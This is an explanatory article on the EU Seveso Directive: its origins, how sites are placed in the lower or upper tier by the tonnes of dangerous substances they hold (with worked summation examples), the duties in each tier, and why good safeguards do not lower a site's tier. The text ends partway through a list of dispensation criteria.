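# How the EU's Seveso Directive sorts chemical sites by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold, and what safety reports, inspections and land-use planning then do

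## What is the Seveso Directive, and whom does it cover?

The Seveso Directive is the European Union's law on preventing major accidents at sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, and on limiting the harm from accidents that still happen. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), is commonly called Seveso III. It covers about 11,000 sites, including refineries, chemical works, fuel depots and power stations. Each site falls into a lower or an upper tier according to the tonnes of dangerous substances present or likely to be present, regardless of its protective equipment. Upper-tier sites have heavier duties.

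### Seveso and Flixborough

The directive is named after Seveso, a small town north of Milan. On 10 July 1976 a reaction ran out of control at the ICMESA chemical plant in neighbouring Meda, and a cloud containing TCDD, an extremely toxic and persistent dioxin, drifted over Seveso and the land around it. ICMESA was a subsidiary of the Swiss firm Givaudan, part of the Hoffmann-La Roche group. It made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of herbicides and bactericides, and TCDD can form during the synthesis. Magenta (2026), in *Seveso, 50 years on*, lists faster production and badly managed procedures among the causes and says thousands of people were exposed.

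For nine days almost nobody outside the company knew what the cloud had contained. According to *Cosa cambiò il disastro di Seveso* (2026), an anniversary account by the Italian news site Il Post, ICMESA told the police only that a substance used in herbicides had escaped. Leaves dried up, animals died, and the mayors of Seveso and Meda warned people not to touch vegetables or soil, while the plant stayed open. The local hospital admitted nineteen children with swellings and sores, and its doctors diagnosed a "toxic dermatosis" without knowing the cause. Givaudan's director had ordered samples on 11 July and had the laboratory's confirmation by 14 July, but the company did not admit to TCDD until 19 July. Public bodies had also known little before the accident. Their only information on the trichlorophenol process was a mention in a document of March 1975, so the local zoning plan did not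 label ICMESA a "harmful industry".

Two years before the Seveso accident, on 1 June 1974, an explosion at a chemical works near the English village of Flixborough killed 28 people, all of them on the site. In the memorandum to its *Proposal for a Council Directive on the Major Accident Hazards* (1979), the European Commission, the executive body that drafts European laws, cited both accidents, along with others at Beek in the Netherlands and Manfredonia in Italy, as reasons for tighter control of hazardous industry.

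When it first proposed a European law instead of leaving each country to reform its own, the Commission had a market motive as well as a safety one. It had reviewed the legislation of the nine countries then in the European Community, the EU's forerunner. Most of these laws dealt with pollution or worker protection in normal operation and had gaps on major accidents. Ireland had no general system and relied on statutes as old as the Public Health Act of 1878. Italy had health laws from 1934 and various later acts. The Netherlands, however, had revised its safety law in 1977 to require firms to write a detailed safety report, and the United Kingdom was drafting notification rules based on the nature and quantity of the substances on a site. The Commission argued that these differences distorted competition because a plant's safety costs depended on the country it was in.

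### The line of directives

The Council of member states' ministers adopted the first Seveso Directive, 82/501/EEC, on 24 June 1982. The directive created the first common rules, requiring manufacturers to take the measures needed to prevent major accidents. Those handling particularly dangerous substances above set quantities also had to send the authorities a safety report.

Directive 96/82/EC, of 9 December 1996, replaced the first directive. It applied the law to whole sites instead of listed industrial activities, and added requirements on safety management, land use and inspection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the control of major-accident hazards* (1994) called it "inflexible and technically unsound" to list some undertakings and leave out others with identical hazards, which let possible sources of accidents escape regulation. Most of the major accidents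 that countries had reported under the first directive came from managerial or organisational failings, so the Commission wanted rules on how a company runs its site as well as on its equipment.

In 2003, after several accidents in 2000 and 2001, Directive 2003/105/EC widened the Seveso rules to cover more mineral processing and mining waste and tightened those for explosives and ammonium nitrate. Directive 2012/18/EU, which has applied since 1 June 2015, tied the list of dangerous substances to the EU's newer system for classifying chemicals and strengthened the public's access to information.

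### Who does what

An EU directive sets a result that member states must achieve, and each state writes it into its own law. The Seveso Directive therefore often words duties as "Member States shall require the operator to" do something. Italy, for example, implemented the current version through a legislative decree in 2015. A company that breaks the rules answers to a national or regional body under national law, not to the EU.

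The operator is the person or company that runs or controls the site, and is primarily responsible for its safety. National law may extend the term to anyone who holds the decisive economic or decision-making power over the site's technical functioning. The operator must notify the authorities of the substances, their quantity and physical form, the activity, and anything in the surroundings that could cause an accident or make one worse. The operator of a new site must do this a reasonable time before construction or operation begins. Every operator must also write and carry out a major-accident prevention policy, which sets out the company's aims, principles and management responsibilities for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must produce a safety report as well.

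The competent authority is the public body that enforces the Directive. It examines the safety reports, inspects the sites and can stop a site from operating if its safeguards are seriously deficient. A member state may appoint several such authorities but must then coordinate them.

The European Commission gathers a report from each member state every four years, organises the exchange of lessons from accidents, and can bring proceedings against a state whose national law falls short, but it does not inspect sites. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (September 2025) recorded that all 27 states had sent in their national measures. The Commission still had six proceedings open over incorrect transposition, ten years after the deadline.

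### Establishment, major accident, hazard, risk

Article 3 of the Directive defines an establishment, or site, as the entire area that one operator controls, if at least one installation there holds dangerous substances. An installation is a technical unit within the establishment, such as a reactor, a warehouse, a jetty or a private railway siding. A refinery with forty storage tanks is therefore one establishment with one tier, and its operator cannot treat each tank as a separate small site.

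A major accident is an event such as a major emission, fire or explosion that results from uncontrolled developments in the operation of a site, involves at least one dangerous substance, and leads to serious danger to human health or the environment. The danger may be immediate or delayed, and may arise inside or outside the site. Dioxin poisoning is an example of delayed danger, because its effects can appear long after exposure. Steady emissions from a chimney are not major accidents, however harmful they may be over the years, because they do not result from uncontrolled developments. The Commission had already made this distinction in 1979, when it separated the routine risks of normal operation from the exceptional risks of explosions, fires and massive releases.

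The two remaining definitions, hazard and risk, are easy to confuse because everyday English treats the words as near-synonyms. A hazard is an intrinsic property of a dangerous substance or a physical situation that has the potential to cause damage. A risk is the likelihood of a specific effect within a given period or in given circumstances. Chlorine is just as toxic in a corroded tank as in a new double-walled one, so the hazard is the same in both. The risk that a chlorine cloud reaches the school across the road within the next year may differ greatly between the two tanks. Better valves, gas detectors and trained staff reduce that risk without making the chlorine less toxic.

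Quantity is distinct from both hazard and risk. Ten tonnes of chlorine are no more poisonous, gram for gram, than one tonne, but an accident could release more. A substance's hazard class and the quantity on site determine whether the Directive covers the site and in which tier. The operator must then assess the risk by working out what could go wrong, how likely it is, and whether the safeguards are good enough. The tier therefore does not show how likely an accident is, and a well-run upper-tier site may well pose less risk to its neighbours than a badly run lower-tier one. Most of the arguments about the Directive, including recurring calls to let good safeguards reduce a site's duties, stem from this separation between classifying a site and assessing its risk.

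Article 3 also covers what happened at Seveso, where TCDD was a by-product of the reaction, not a product that ICMESA kept in stock. Under the current definition, a substance counts as present if the site holds it, if the operator expects to hold it, or if it is reasonable to foresee that a process running out of control may generate it.

### "All necessary measures"

Article 5 contains the central duty. Member states must oblige operators in both tiers to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and to limit the harm to people and the environment when one occurs. Prevention will sometimes fail, so the duty covers a wall that keeps a tank's spill from spreading as much as a gauge that prevents the spill.

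Under the second paragraph of the article, the operator must be able to prove to the competent authority, at any time and particularly during inspections, that it has taken these measures. The burden of proof is on the company, so an inspector does not first have to show that a plant is unsafe. An operator that cannot document its safeguards has trouble meeting this requirement, even if the safeguards are good.

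Neither Article 3 nor Article 5 defines "necessary", lists required equipment or sets a numerical limit on risk. This leaves room for judgement by operators and authorities, and for differences between countries. The standard can also change as techniques improve, without a new law each time.

The general duty to prevent major accidents predates the division into lower and upper tiers. The 1979 proposal applied it to any industrial activity involving dangerous substances, and required the fuller procedure, including a detailed safety report, only above set quantities. Article 5 of the current Directive limits the duty to establishments, which by definition hold at least the lower-tier quantity. A site just below that quantity has no duties under the Directive, though worker-safety and environmental law still apply.

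### What falls outside

Article 2 exempts military establishments and military storage facilities from the Directive. It also exempts the hazards of ionising radiation, but ordinary toxic or flammable chemicals at a nuclear plant can still be covered because the exemption applies only to the radiation. Article 2 also excludes transport by road, rail, water or air, temporary storage directly related to that transport at docks and marshalling yards, and pipelines outside a site.

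The Directive exempts the exploration, extraction and processing of minerals in mines, quarries and boreholes. It also exempts offshore oil and gas operations, offshore underground gas storage and landfill sites. But it does apply to onshore underground gas storage, in salt cavities or disused mines for instance, to chemical and thermal processing of minerals where dangerous substances are involved, and to working tailings ponds and dams that contain such substances.

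Article 2 sets these boundaries mostly by where the laws on the transport of dangerous goods, military sites and radiation apply, rather than by the size of the hazard. A rail tanker of chlorine in a marshalling yard is outside the Directive, but the same tanker on a chemical company's private siding is inside it, because a siding that serves an installation is part of the installation.

### How many sites, and of what kind

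In its 2025 report, the European Commission counted 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states in 2022. From 2019 to 2022, an average of 43% were upper-tier and 57% lower-tier, which would mean about 4,750 upper-tier and 6,300 lower-tier sites in 2022. Germany had 34% of the total, France 11%, Italy 9%, Spain 8% and Poland 4%, about two thirds together.

Power generation, supply and distribution, rather than chemical works, was the largest category, with 15% of sites, followed by fuel storage with 11% and wholesale and retail with 9%. Whether the Directive covers a site depends on how much of a dangerous substance it holds, whatever the company's industry.

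The Commission's figures for growth are inconsistent. It reports a rise of 168 sites since the previous reporting period, but its 2018 total for the same 27 countries, 10,836, is 223 below the later total of 11,059. By either figure, the number of sites grew by about 2% or less in four years. If the 2018 total includes the United Kingdom, the number fell by 717, but only because the country, which had 8% of all sites that year, left the EU.

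Newer figures are rougher or cover single countries. For the fiftieth anniversary of the accident in July 2026, the Commission gave a figure of about 11,000 sites, Magenta reports. In Italy, *Establishments with a risk of major accident*, an indicator page from the national environmental institute ISPRA, shows 971 sites on 30 November 2025, up from 932 in June, though ISPRA rates the trend as stable. Any EU-wide total is slightly approximate, partly because sites drop out when their stocks fall below the lower-tier quantity and return when they rise again. Countries also have no fixed date for updating their entries, so the European dataset may mix different years, according to the European Environment Agency's manual for reporting authorities, *Reporting of establishment information under the Seveso Directive (eSPIRS)*. The next full set of national reports, for 2023 to 2026, is due in 2027.

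## How does the stock of chemicals decide a site's tier?

Annex I of the Directive lists dangerous substances, almost all with two qualifying quantities in tonnes. A site is lower-tier if it holds at least the first quantity and upper-tier if it holds at least the second. The operator finds the entry for each substance and works out the largest amount the site is likely to hold at once. If no single substance reaches its qualifying quantity, the operator adds the stocks together as fractions of their qualifying quantities.

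### Finding the entry

Part 1 of the annex covers whole categories of hazard, taken from Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008, the EU law on classifying and labelling chemicals, known as CLP. Section H covers health hazards, section P physical hazards such as explosives and flammable gases, and section E dangers to life in water. Section O covers substances that react violently with water or give off flammable or toxic gas when wet.

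The lowest thresholds in Part 1 apply to the most acutely toxic substances (category H1), at 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 20 tonnes for the upper. The next category, H2, includes gases that are toxic to inhale and starts at 50 and 200 tonnes. Flammable gases start at 10 and 50 tonnes, and the substances most harmful to aquatic life at 100 and 200.

Section H covers acute poisoning and organ damage after a single exposure, and has no category for substances that cause cancer after years of contact. According to the European Commission's *Directive 2012/18/EC* (2016), a set of answers to questions from national authorities, a carcinogen counts only if it also has one of the hazards in Part 1 or if Part 2 names it. The Commission worked out the answers with member state representatives, but warns that they are not its official position and that only the European Court of Justice can give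 a final interpretation.

Part 2 has 48 entries for named substances or groups of substances. One entry covers seventeen carcinogens, and its lower-tier and upper-tier quantities of 0.5 and 2 tonnes apply to their combined total, so a site can reach the upper tier with less than 2 tonnes of each. When Part 2 names a substance, the quantities there replace those of its category.

| Named substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
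|---|---|---|
| Petroleum products and alternative fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 |
| Dioxins and furans, in TCDD equivalent | none | 0.001 |

A substance's own entry can set much lower thresholds than its hazard category would. The European Commission's *Annex (part 1) to the Commission Regulation (EU)* (2017), a draft of the CLP classification table, puts phosgene in acute toxicity category 2, which would mean thresholds of 50 tonnes for the lower tier and 200 tonnes for the upper tier. Phosgene's own entry sets them at 300 kg and 750 kg.

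Ammonia's own entry instead raises the quantity at which the directive starts to apply. A substance with several hazards normally takes the lowest quantities that any of them would give it. ECHA's *Notified classification and labelling according to CLP criteria*, the EU chemicals agency's record of classifications that companies submit, lists ammonia as both a flammable and a toxic gas. As a flammable gas, ammonia would be covered from 10 tonnes, but its own entry sets the threshold at 50 tonnes.

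Petroleum products have the highest quantities in the table, starting at 2,500 tonnes. The Commission describes them as typically flammable, harmful to aquatic life, or both, and the relevant category of harm to aquatic life (E2) starts at only 200 tonnes. It says the figure for petroleum products is higher because the technology and safety systems for petrol are highly standardised and because legislators did not want to cover small petrol stations. The threshold thus partly reflects safeguards across the whole industry, and it is the same for a depot with poor tank gauges as for one with excellent gauges.

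The petroleum entry is also narrower than it looks. According to the Commission, it does not cover pentane that a refinery has separated from crude oil, so the operator has to classify that pentane by its own hazards. Nor does the entry cover a chemical merely because someone will later blend it into petrol.

The gap between the two tiers also varies by substance. A chlorine site at the lower-tier quantity moves to the upper tier when its stock reaches two and a half times that amount, while a hydrogen site moves up at ten times its lower-tier quantity. Methyl isocyanate, the gas released in the Bhopal disaster of 1984, is one of six entries with no lower-tier figure. The Commission interprets the duties for such a substance as beginning only at the upper-tier quantity. Under this interpretation, a site that holds only methyl isocyanate has no duties under the Directive at 140 kg but has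 all of them at 150 kg.

### Counting the tonnes

Operators count the maximum quantity that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time across the whole site. A fuel depot that fills its tanks every autumn has to count the autumn peak, even if the tanks are low in April. The Directive has no exemption for short peaks. When national authorities asked about sites that exceed a threshold quantity for less than six months, the Commission answered that the Directive can apply even for a short period.

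A site can also leave the Directive for a time by cutting its stock. The Commission noted that the operator may prefer to keep complying, to avoid having to submit its notification and safety report again when its stock rises again.

In one question to the Commission, the operator of a warehouse storing 20 tonnes of very toxic substances wanted to leave 15 of them out of the total as goods in transit. If the substances are in category H1, counting 5 tonnes would put the warehouse in the lower tier, and counting all 20 would put it in the upper tier. The Commission rejected the argument because the warehouse exists to store such goods and continuously holds 20 tonnes of them. At airports, the Commission does not count fuel in the tanks of parked aircraft, but it does count kerosene in the airport's own storage and distribution system.

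The operator must also count dangerous substances that could foreseeably form if a process or storage went out of control. For dioxins, the only qualifying quantity is one kilogram. Annex I weights each dioxin by its toxicity relative to TCDD, the compound released at Seveso. The least toxic dioxin listed has a factor of 0.0003, so about 3.3 tonnes of it count as one kilogram of TCDD. A plant like ICMESA's would be upper-tier if a runaway reaction could foreseeably generate a kilogram of TCDD, even if the plant stored no dioxin.

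The Directive gives no method for estimating how much of a dangerous substance a runaway reaction would generate. Most of the count involves adding up recorded quantities, but this estimate requires chemical judgement, and competent engineers could disagree about it.

CLP sets concentration limits below which a mixture no longer takes the classification of the substance in it. At or above the limit, the operator treats the whole mixture as the pure substance. The Commission gives the example of methanol, whose qualifying quantities are 500 and 5,000 tonnes. Any solution with at least 10% methanol counts as methanol, so 600 tonnes of a 10% solution makes a site lower-tier, although it contains only 60 tonnes of methanol. For fireworks and other explosive articles, the operator counts only the explosive inside, provided that its weight is known.

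Waste also counts. Its composition is often uncertain, so the operator has to classify it from its origin, tests or practical experience and assign it to the closest category. Contaminated soil can therefore bring a site under the Directive when it is stored in a heap, but not while it is still in the ground.

### Adding up fractions

A site may hold many substances, each below its own quantity, that are dangerous in combination. The summation rule covers this case. For each substance the operator divides the quantity on site, *q*, by the qualifying quantity, *Q*, and adds the results:

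*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + *q*₃/*Q*₃ + …

A site is upper-tier if the total is 1 or more using the upper-tier quantities. If not, the operator repeats the calculation with the lower-tier quantities, and the site is lower-tier if that total is 1 or more.

In an example from the Commission's answers, a company holds 4 tonnes each of ethylene oxide and propylene oxide, both of which have a lower-tier quantity of 5 tonnes. Neither reaches 5 tonnes, but 4/5 + 4/5 = 1.6, which is above 1, so the site is lower-tier.

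The operator has to calculate the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and include a substance in every sum for which it has a relevant hazard. A total of at least 1 in any sum is enough to put the site in the tier being tested. Section O hazards do not count towards any of the three sums. The Commission advises adding substances within each of Section O's three categories but never across them, because the hazards are fundamentally distinct.

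Suppose that a site holds 20 tonnes of chlorine and 40 tonnes of ammonia. Chlorine is below its upper-tier quantity of 25 tonnes, and ammonia is far below its 200. The sum is

20/25 + 40/200 = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0

and the site is upper-tier. Which of the three sums is this? ECHA lists chlorine as toxic by inhalation, as an oxidising gas and as very toxic to aquatic life, so it enters all three. Ammonia does too, as a toxic gas, a flammable gas and a danger to aquatic life. The Commission's guidance is to use a named substance's own quantity in every sum, not the quantity of the category, so all three totals are 1.0.

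With 15 tonnes of chlorine instead of 20, the total falls to 15/25 + 40/200 = 0.8. The site is then lower-tier, because 15 tonnes of chlorine is still above the lower-tier quantity of 10 tonnes.

The calculation does not include equipment. If the operator fits a scrubber to absorb escaping chlorine, or builds a second containment wall around the tank, the total stays at 1.0 because the substance and the tonnage are the same. Removing one tonne of chlorine lowers the total to 0.96 and puts the site in the lower tier.

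The formula also counts some substances more heavily than others. One tonne of chlorine counts as much as eight tonnes of ammonia in the upper-tier calculation and five in the lower-tier calculation. The ratios differ because the EU did not set the upper-tier thresholds at a fixed multiple of the lower-tier ones.

The three sums can give different answers when the substances have less in common. For example, a site might hold 150 tonnes of a toxic liquid in category H2 that has no other hazard, and 30 tonnes of hydrogen, which is flammable but not toxic. The toxic liquid contributes 150/200 = 0.75 to the health sum, and the hydrogen contributes 30/50 = 0.6 to the physical sum. A single sum would give 1.35 and make the site upper-tier. Because the Directive adds health and physical hazards separately, neither total reaches 1 and the site is lower-tier.

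An unnamed substance with several hazards has a different qualifying quantity in each sum. Hydrogen cyanide, for example, has no entry in Part 2, and the European Commission's draft classification table lists it as a highly flammable liquid, an acute poison and a danger to aquatic life. The operator divides its tonnage by 50 or 200 in the health sum, 10 or 50 in the physical sum, and 100 or 200 in the environmental sum, depending on the tier being tested. When it is the only substance on site, the lowest pair applies, so ten tonnes bring the site into the lower tier because hydrogen cyanide is flammable.

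The Commission's example formula for adding chlorine to unnamed substances that are dangerous to aquatic life divides the quantity of those substances by 200 tonnes for the lower tier. In Annex I, 200 tonnes is the upper-tier quantity for that category, and the lower-tier quantity is 100 tonnes. An operator who copied the formula would halve the contribution of those substances to the lower-tier total.

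### Leaving out small, isolated amounts

Large chemical sites have drums and cylinders in laboratories, workshops and water-treatment rooms. The operator does not have to count them all, and may ignore an amount of up to 2% of the relevant qualifying quantity, but only if it is kept where it cannot start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

In the upper-tier calculation, 2% of the chlorine threshold is half a tonne. Suppose the site in the example keeps 19.6 of its 20 tonnes of chlorine in the main tank and 0.4 tonnes in cylinders in a remote pump house. The cylinders don't count, the sum is 19.6/25 + 40/200 = 0.984, and the site is lower-tier. If the cylinders stand next to the ammonia tank, where a fire or burst could damage the tank, they count, and the site is upper-tier again.

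The Commission confirmed that an operator may leave out a small amount in one place even when the site holds much more of the same substance elsewhere. It did not address how many such amounts an operator may leave out in total, which could matter for a site that divides its stock among many small stores.

The 2% test also applies separately to each hazard. Three tonnes of hydrogen cyanide is more than 2% of the 50-tonne quantity used in the physical sum (one tonne), but less than 2% of the 200-tonne quantities used in the health and environmental sums (four tonnes). If the location is safe, the hydrogen cyanide counts only as a flammable liquid.

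According to the Commission, an upper-tier operator that leaves small, isolated quantities out of the sum must still mention them in the safety report and explain why they present no major-accident hazard.

### Form and process conditions

The same chemical can be much more dangerous hot than cold, or as powder than as lumps. Annex I partly accounts for this by setting different threshold quantities for the same substance in different conditions. The ranges are widest for flammable liquids and for ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of fertilisers and explosives.

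| Substance and condition | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Flammable liquid, most flammable category, or kept above its boiling point (P5a) | 10 | 50 |
| Other flammable liquid, in process conditions that may create a major-accident hazard (P5b) | 50 | 200 |
| Other flammable liquid (P5c) | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Ammonium nitrate compound fertiliser that can sustain its own decomposition | 5,000 | 10,000 |
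| Ammonium nitrate, fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Ammonium nitrate, technical grade | 350 | 2,500 |
| Ammonium nitrate, off-specification or failing the detonation test | 10 | 50 |

Carbon disulphide, a solvent, is in the second most flammable category in the draft classification table. Sixty tonnes of it in a cool storage tank are far below the 5,000-tonne threshold in entry P5c and do not bring a site under the Directive. If the operator keeps the same sixty tonnes in a pressurised vessel heated above the solvent's boiling point of about 46 °C, entry P5a applies and the site is upper-tier. Much of the liquid leaking from the hot vessel would turn into vapour at once, instead of forming a pool as it would from the cool tank.

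Entry P5b is less clear because the Directive gives high pressure and high temperature as examples of the conditions it covers but sets no figures for either. Operators and authorities have to judge case by case whether a warm reactor's conditions may create a major-accident hazard. If they may, the reactor belongs in P5b, with a threshold of 50 tonnes. Otherwise it belongs in P5c, with a threshold of 5,000 tonnes.

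The grade of ammonium nitrate depends on its composition, its test results and sometimes what has happened to it. The technical grade covers material that is more than 80% ammonium nitrate with at most 0.2% combustible substances, or 70% to 80% ammonium nitrate with at most 0.4%. The off-specification entry covers material that a manufacturer has rejected during production and fertiliser that users have returned for reworking because it no longer meets the specification. Sixty tonnes of sound fertiliser-grade product in a warehouse create no duties, but the site becomes upper-tier if the manufacturer sets that amount aside as rejects.

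Some other named entries depend on the substance's form. Nickel compounds count under their own entry only as inhalable powder, and hydrogen chloride only as a liquefied gas. The lower-tier threshold for potassium nitrate fertiliser is 5,000 tonnes in granules and 1,250 tonnes in crystals.

The threshold for fireworks depends partly on their packaging. Explosives in the mildest transport class, Division 1.4, enter the lower tier at 50 tonnes. If the operator unpacks or repacks them, the threshold drops to 10 tonnes unless the operator can show that they still behave as Division 1.4. This is because the test that determines an article's class is done on the article as packed.

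Most named substances have the same thresholds whatever their temperature or pressure. The Commission has said that these thresholds still apply to a gas kept as a liquid above its boiling point, because it is the same substance. The lower-tier threshold for ammonia is therefore 50 tonnes whether it is stored cold in an insulated tank or under pressure, though it would escape quite differently in each case. Seven entries near the end of Part 2 are exceptions. For instance, the lower-tier threshold for methyl acrylate is 500 tonnes, but it drops to the 10 tonnes of entry P5a if the operator keeps the substance above its boiling point.

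An operator can therefore change a site's tier by running a process at a lower temperature, switching to a less dangerous grade of a substance or holding less of it. All three change what a release could involve.

### The duties in each tier

The European Union divided the duties between the tiers as follows.

| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary measures to prevent accidents and limit their effects | Yes | Yes |
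| Notification to the competent authority | Yes | Yes |
| Major-accident prevention policy, with a review at least every five years | Yes | Yes |
| Means of carrying out the policy | Safety management system or other proportionate arrangements | Safety management system |
| Safety report, with a review at least every five years | No | Yes |
| Internal emergency plan, with a test at least every three years | No | Yes |
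| External emergency plan, which public authorities write | No | Yes, unless the authority gives reasons for waiving it |
| Information for land-use planning | When the authority asks | In the safety report |
| Information to the public | Basic facts permanently available | Also sent to people at risk at least every five years, with the safety report and inventory on request |
| Longest gap between routine site visits | Three years | One year |

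An authority may change the default intervals between visits if it bases its inspection programme on a systematic appraisal of the hazards at the sites concerned. Operators can withhold some information from the public, but must then provide an amended report, such as a non-technical summary.

If the competent authority finds that the closeness of several Seveso sites increases the risk or consequences of an accident, their operators must exchange information and account for the combined hazard in their plans. This applies to both tiers, so it can affect a lower-tier site that would draw little attention on its own.

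### Moving between tiers

If the operator with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 40 tonnes of ammonia raises the chlorine to 20 tonnes, the site moves to the upper tier. Article 3(5) treats a site that changes tier because of a modification to its installations or activities as a new establishment, even if it has operated for decades. A reasonable time before the change, the operator must therefore update the notification and the prevention policy, and produce a safety report and an internal emergency plan. Article 11 also requires the operator to review the safety management system and inform the authority in advance.

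The authority must examine the safety report and send the operator its conclusions, and it can forbid the change if the safeguards are seriously deficient. The public authorities have two years after receiving the operator's information to write the external emergency plan for the surrounding streets, so the extra chlorine can arrive before that plan is ready.

A site can also change tier without a decision by its operator, for example when a new classification moves one of its substances into a stricter category. The Directive calls such a site an "other establishment" and allows it more time, with one year for the notification and the prevention policy and two years for the safety report and the internal emergency plan.

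The same rules apply when a site moves down. An operator that cuts its chlorine from 20 tonnes to 15 must tell the authority beforehand and update its notification and prevention policy, but it no longer needs a safety report or an internal emergency plan. If it cuts its stocks until every sum calculated with the lower-tier quantities is below 1, the Directive no longer applies to it.

Changes within a tier may need a notice too. Article 7 requires the operator to inform the authority in advance of any "significant" increase or decrease in a dangerous substance, but the Directive does not define "significant". The European Commission considered 10% a reasonable figure in many cases but too high for very large stocks. For a depot with 100,000 tonnes of petrol, it would be 10,000 tonnes. Member states have to report any fire, explosion or accidental discharge that involves at least 5% of the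 upper-tier quantity, which for petrol is 1,250 tonnes. If that amount is also significant as a change in stock, the depot's operator may have to announce a change of little more than 1%.

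## Why do safeguards not lower the tier, and has the law ever let them?

The EU decides which sites to examine by the harm their stocks could do and judges the safeguards afterwards, so safeguards do not lower a site's tier. No version of the Directive has let an operator move to the lower tier by proving that it has good equipment and management, though until 2015 authorities could accept a narrower safety report from some upper-tier sites. In 2010 the European Commission proposed letting member states exempt individual sites from most duties, but Parliament and the Council dropped the idea. The present Directive provides only for excluding a whole substance, everywhere in the EU.

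### Reasons for counting stock alone

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), known as Seveso II, extended the law to every site with enough dangerous substances to cause a major accident. That test is based on the harm a stock could do. A better valve makes a chlorine leak less likely, but it does not reduce the harm twenty tonnes of chlorine would do in the surrounding streets if the valve failed.

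*Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances* (2010), the European Commission's proposal for the present Directive, also uses quantity to keep the burden proportionate. EU law must not impose more than its aim requires, and the Commission met this condition by making the rules stricter as stocks grow.

Another reason was equal treatment across countries. In 1994 the European Commission had found that national measures under the first directive gave people differing levels of protection, and in 2010 it warned again that such differences could distort competition. If safeguards could lower a site's tier, each authority would have to decide how much a scrubber or a trained night shift is worth. That takes far more judgement than counting tonnes, so two identical plants could end up in different tiers.

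Another argument against lowering a site's tier for good safeguards is that the operator would no longer have to write the safety report, which the authority needs to check those safeguards. Only upper-tier sites must write this report, which sets out the accident scenarios, the measures against each one and some evidence that the measures work. By contrast, an authority can check the quantity of dangerous substances on a site before anyone has analysed the risk.

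Safeguards that look separate can also fail together. Suppose a tank has an alarm and an automatic shut-off valve, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But the same technician may have set both wrongly, or both may depend on the same power supply. If one failure in ten has such a shared cause, both fail about one time in 900, roughly eleven times as often. An authority that treated the two as independent could move the site to a lower tier because of that error.

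IEEP's *Major-accident hazards (COMAH)* (2012), a chapter in the Institute for European Environmental Policy's manual of EU law, reports a Commission analysis of 130 major accidents since 1982. The Commission concluded that existing knowledge and proper management could have prevented 95% of them. This figure cannot settle whether safeguards should lower a site's tier, because it covers only sites that had accidents and not the well-run ones that avoided them. A missing precaution is also easier to identify after an accident than before. Supporters of a rule based only on quantity can take the figure as evidence that safeguards often fail in use, so it is unwise to relax supervision because a site has good equipment. Critics can argue that it shows how much good management achieves, and that the law should reward it.

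Legislators have also used the quantities to respond to accidents. After the leak at Bhopal, which killed at least 3,000 people, a 1987 directive added some substances and lowered the thresholds for others. The changes affected chlorine, phosgene and methyl isocyanate, among others. In 1988, after a spill from the Sandoz plant in Basle had polluted the Rhine, another directive brought more warehouses under the law. Both directives applied regardless of a site's safeguards, and no authority had to assess those safeguards first.

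In 1994 the Commission proposed that if a group of neighbouring sites made an accident more likely and together held an upper-tier quantity, each should have to write a safety report. The Council did not adopt this, and required such neighbours only to exchange information and cooperate.

### Equal stocks, unequal risks

Two hypothetical depots each hold 25 tonnes of chlorine. One keeps it in a closed building with gas detectors, automatic valves and a scrubber, and a release would reach the neighbours once in 100,000 years. The other keeps it in an outdoor tank with a hand-operated valve, and a release would reach the neighbours once in 1,000 years. Both are upper-tier, so both need a safety report and emergency plans. Without a risk-based inspection programme, both also get a visit every year, although a day of inspection would do far more good at the second.

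The only improvement that counts under the rule is a smaller stock. Cutting the stock from 25 tonnes to 15 makes either depot lower-tier and reduces its worst possible release by 40%. But a depot that still uses 300 tonnes a year may then take thirty deliveries of 10 tonnes instead of fifteen of 20. Staff have to connect and disconnect a hose for each delivery, and each tanker arrives by public road, where the Directive does not apply. Whether the total risk falls depends on details that the tier calculation leaves out.

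How much these defects matter depends on what the upper tier adds. Operators in both tiers must take all necessary measures, so the tier does not set the standard of safety. The upper tier mainly adds proof that the measures are in place, emergency planning and information for the public. The well-protected depot therefore has to document what it already does, while the less protected one has to improve or risk closure.

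There is little evidence on cost. IEEP mentions a 2008 report on the effectiveness of Seveso II that sought the views of industry in eight member states and concluded that the directive had improved safety with little impact on competitiveness. This suggests that the burden is tolerable overall, but such a general finding cannot show whether the sites with the best safeguards bear an unfair share of it.

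Also, only a risk analysis could supply the two accident frequencies in the example. An operator could volunteer the analysis and ask for lighter duties in return, which would give the authority evidence for its decision. But detectors age and experienced staff leave, so the authority would need inspections and updated reports to know that the site still deserved lighter duties. Those inspections and reports are among the duties that would be removed.

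That reply is much weaker when the protection comes from the substance itself. A toxic metal compound in solid blocks cannot drift over a town, even if the site skips a maintenance check. In 2010 the European Commission acknowledged that changes in chemical classification could bring substances under the Directive automatically, whether or not they presented a major-accident hazard. The relief that the EU has granted or considered was largely designed for such cases.

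### Narrower safety reports, 1996 to 2015

Article 9(6) of Seveso II allowed a member state to limit the information in a safety report if particular substances at the site, or in part of it, were "in a state incapable of creating a major-accident hazard". In practice, the operator had to demonstrate this to the satisfaction of the competent authority. The report could then concentrate on the hazards that remained.

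In the 1994 draft, each authority would have published its own criteria, and the Commission would have harmonised them only if necessary. The Council instead told the Commission to set common criteria before the directive took effect. The result was the European Commission's *Harmonised criteria for dispensations according to Article 9 of Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1998), also known as Decision 98/433/EC. It contained four criteria, any one of which was enough:

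- **Physical form:** the substance is a solid, and neither normal nor reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions could cause a dangerous release of matter or energy.
- **Containment and quantities:** the packaging and the amounts are such that even the largest release possible "under any circumstances" could not create a major-accident hazard.
- **Location and quantities:** the amounts are small enough, and far enough from other dangerous substances, that they can neither cause a major accident nor set one off elsewhere.
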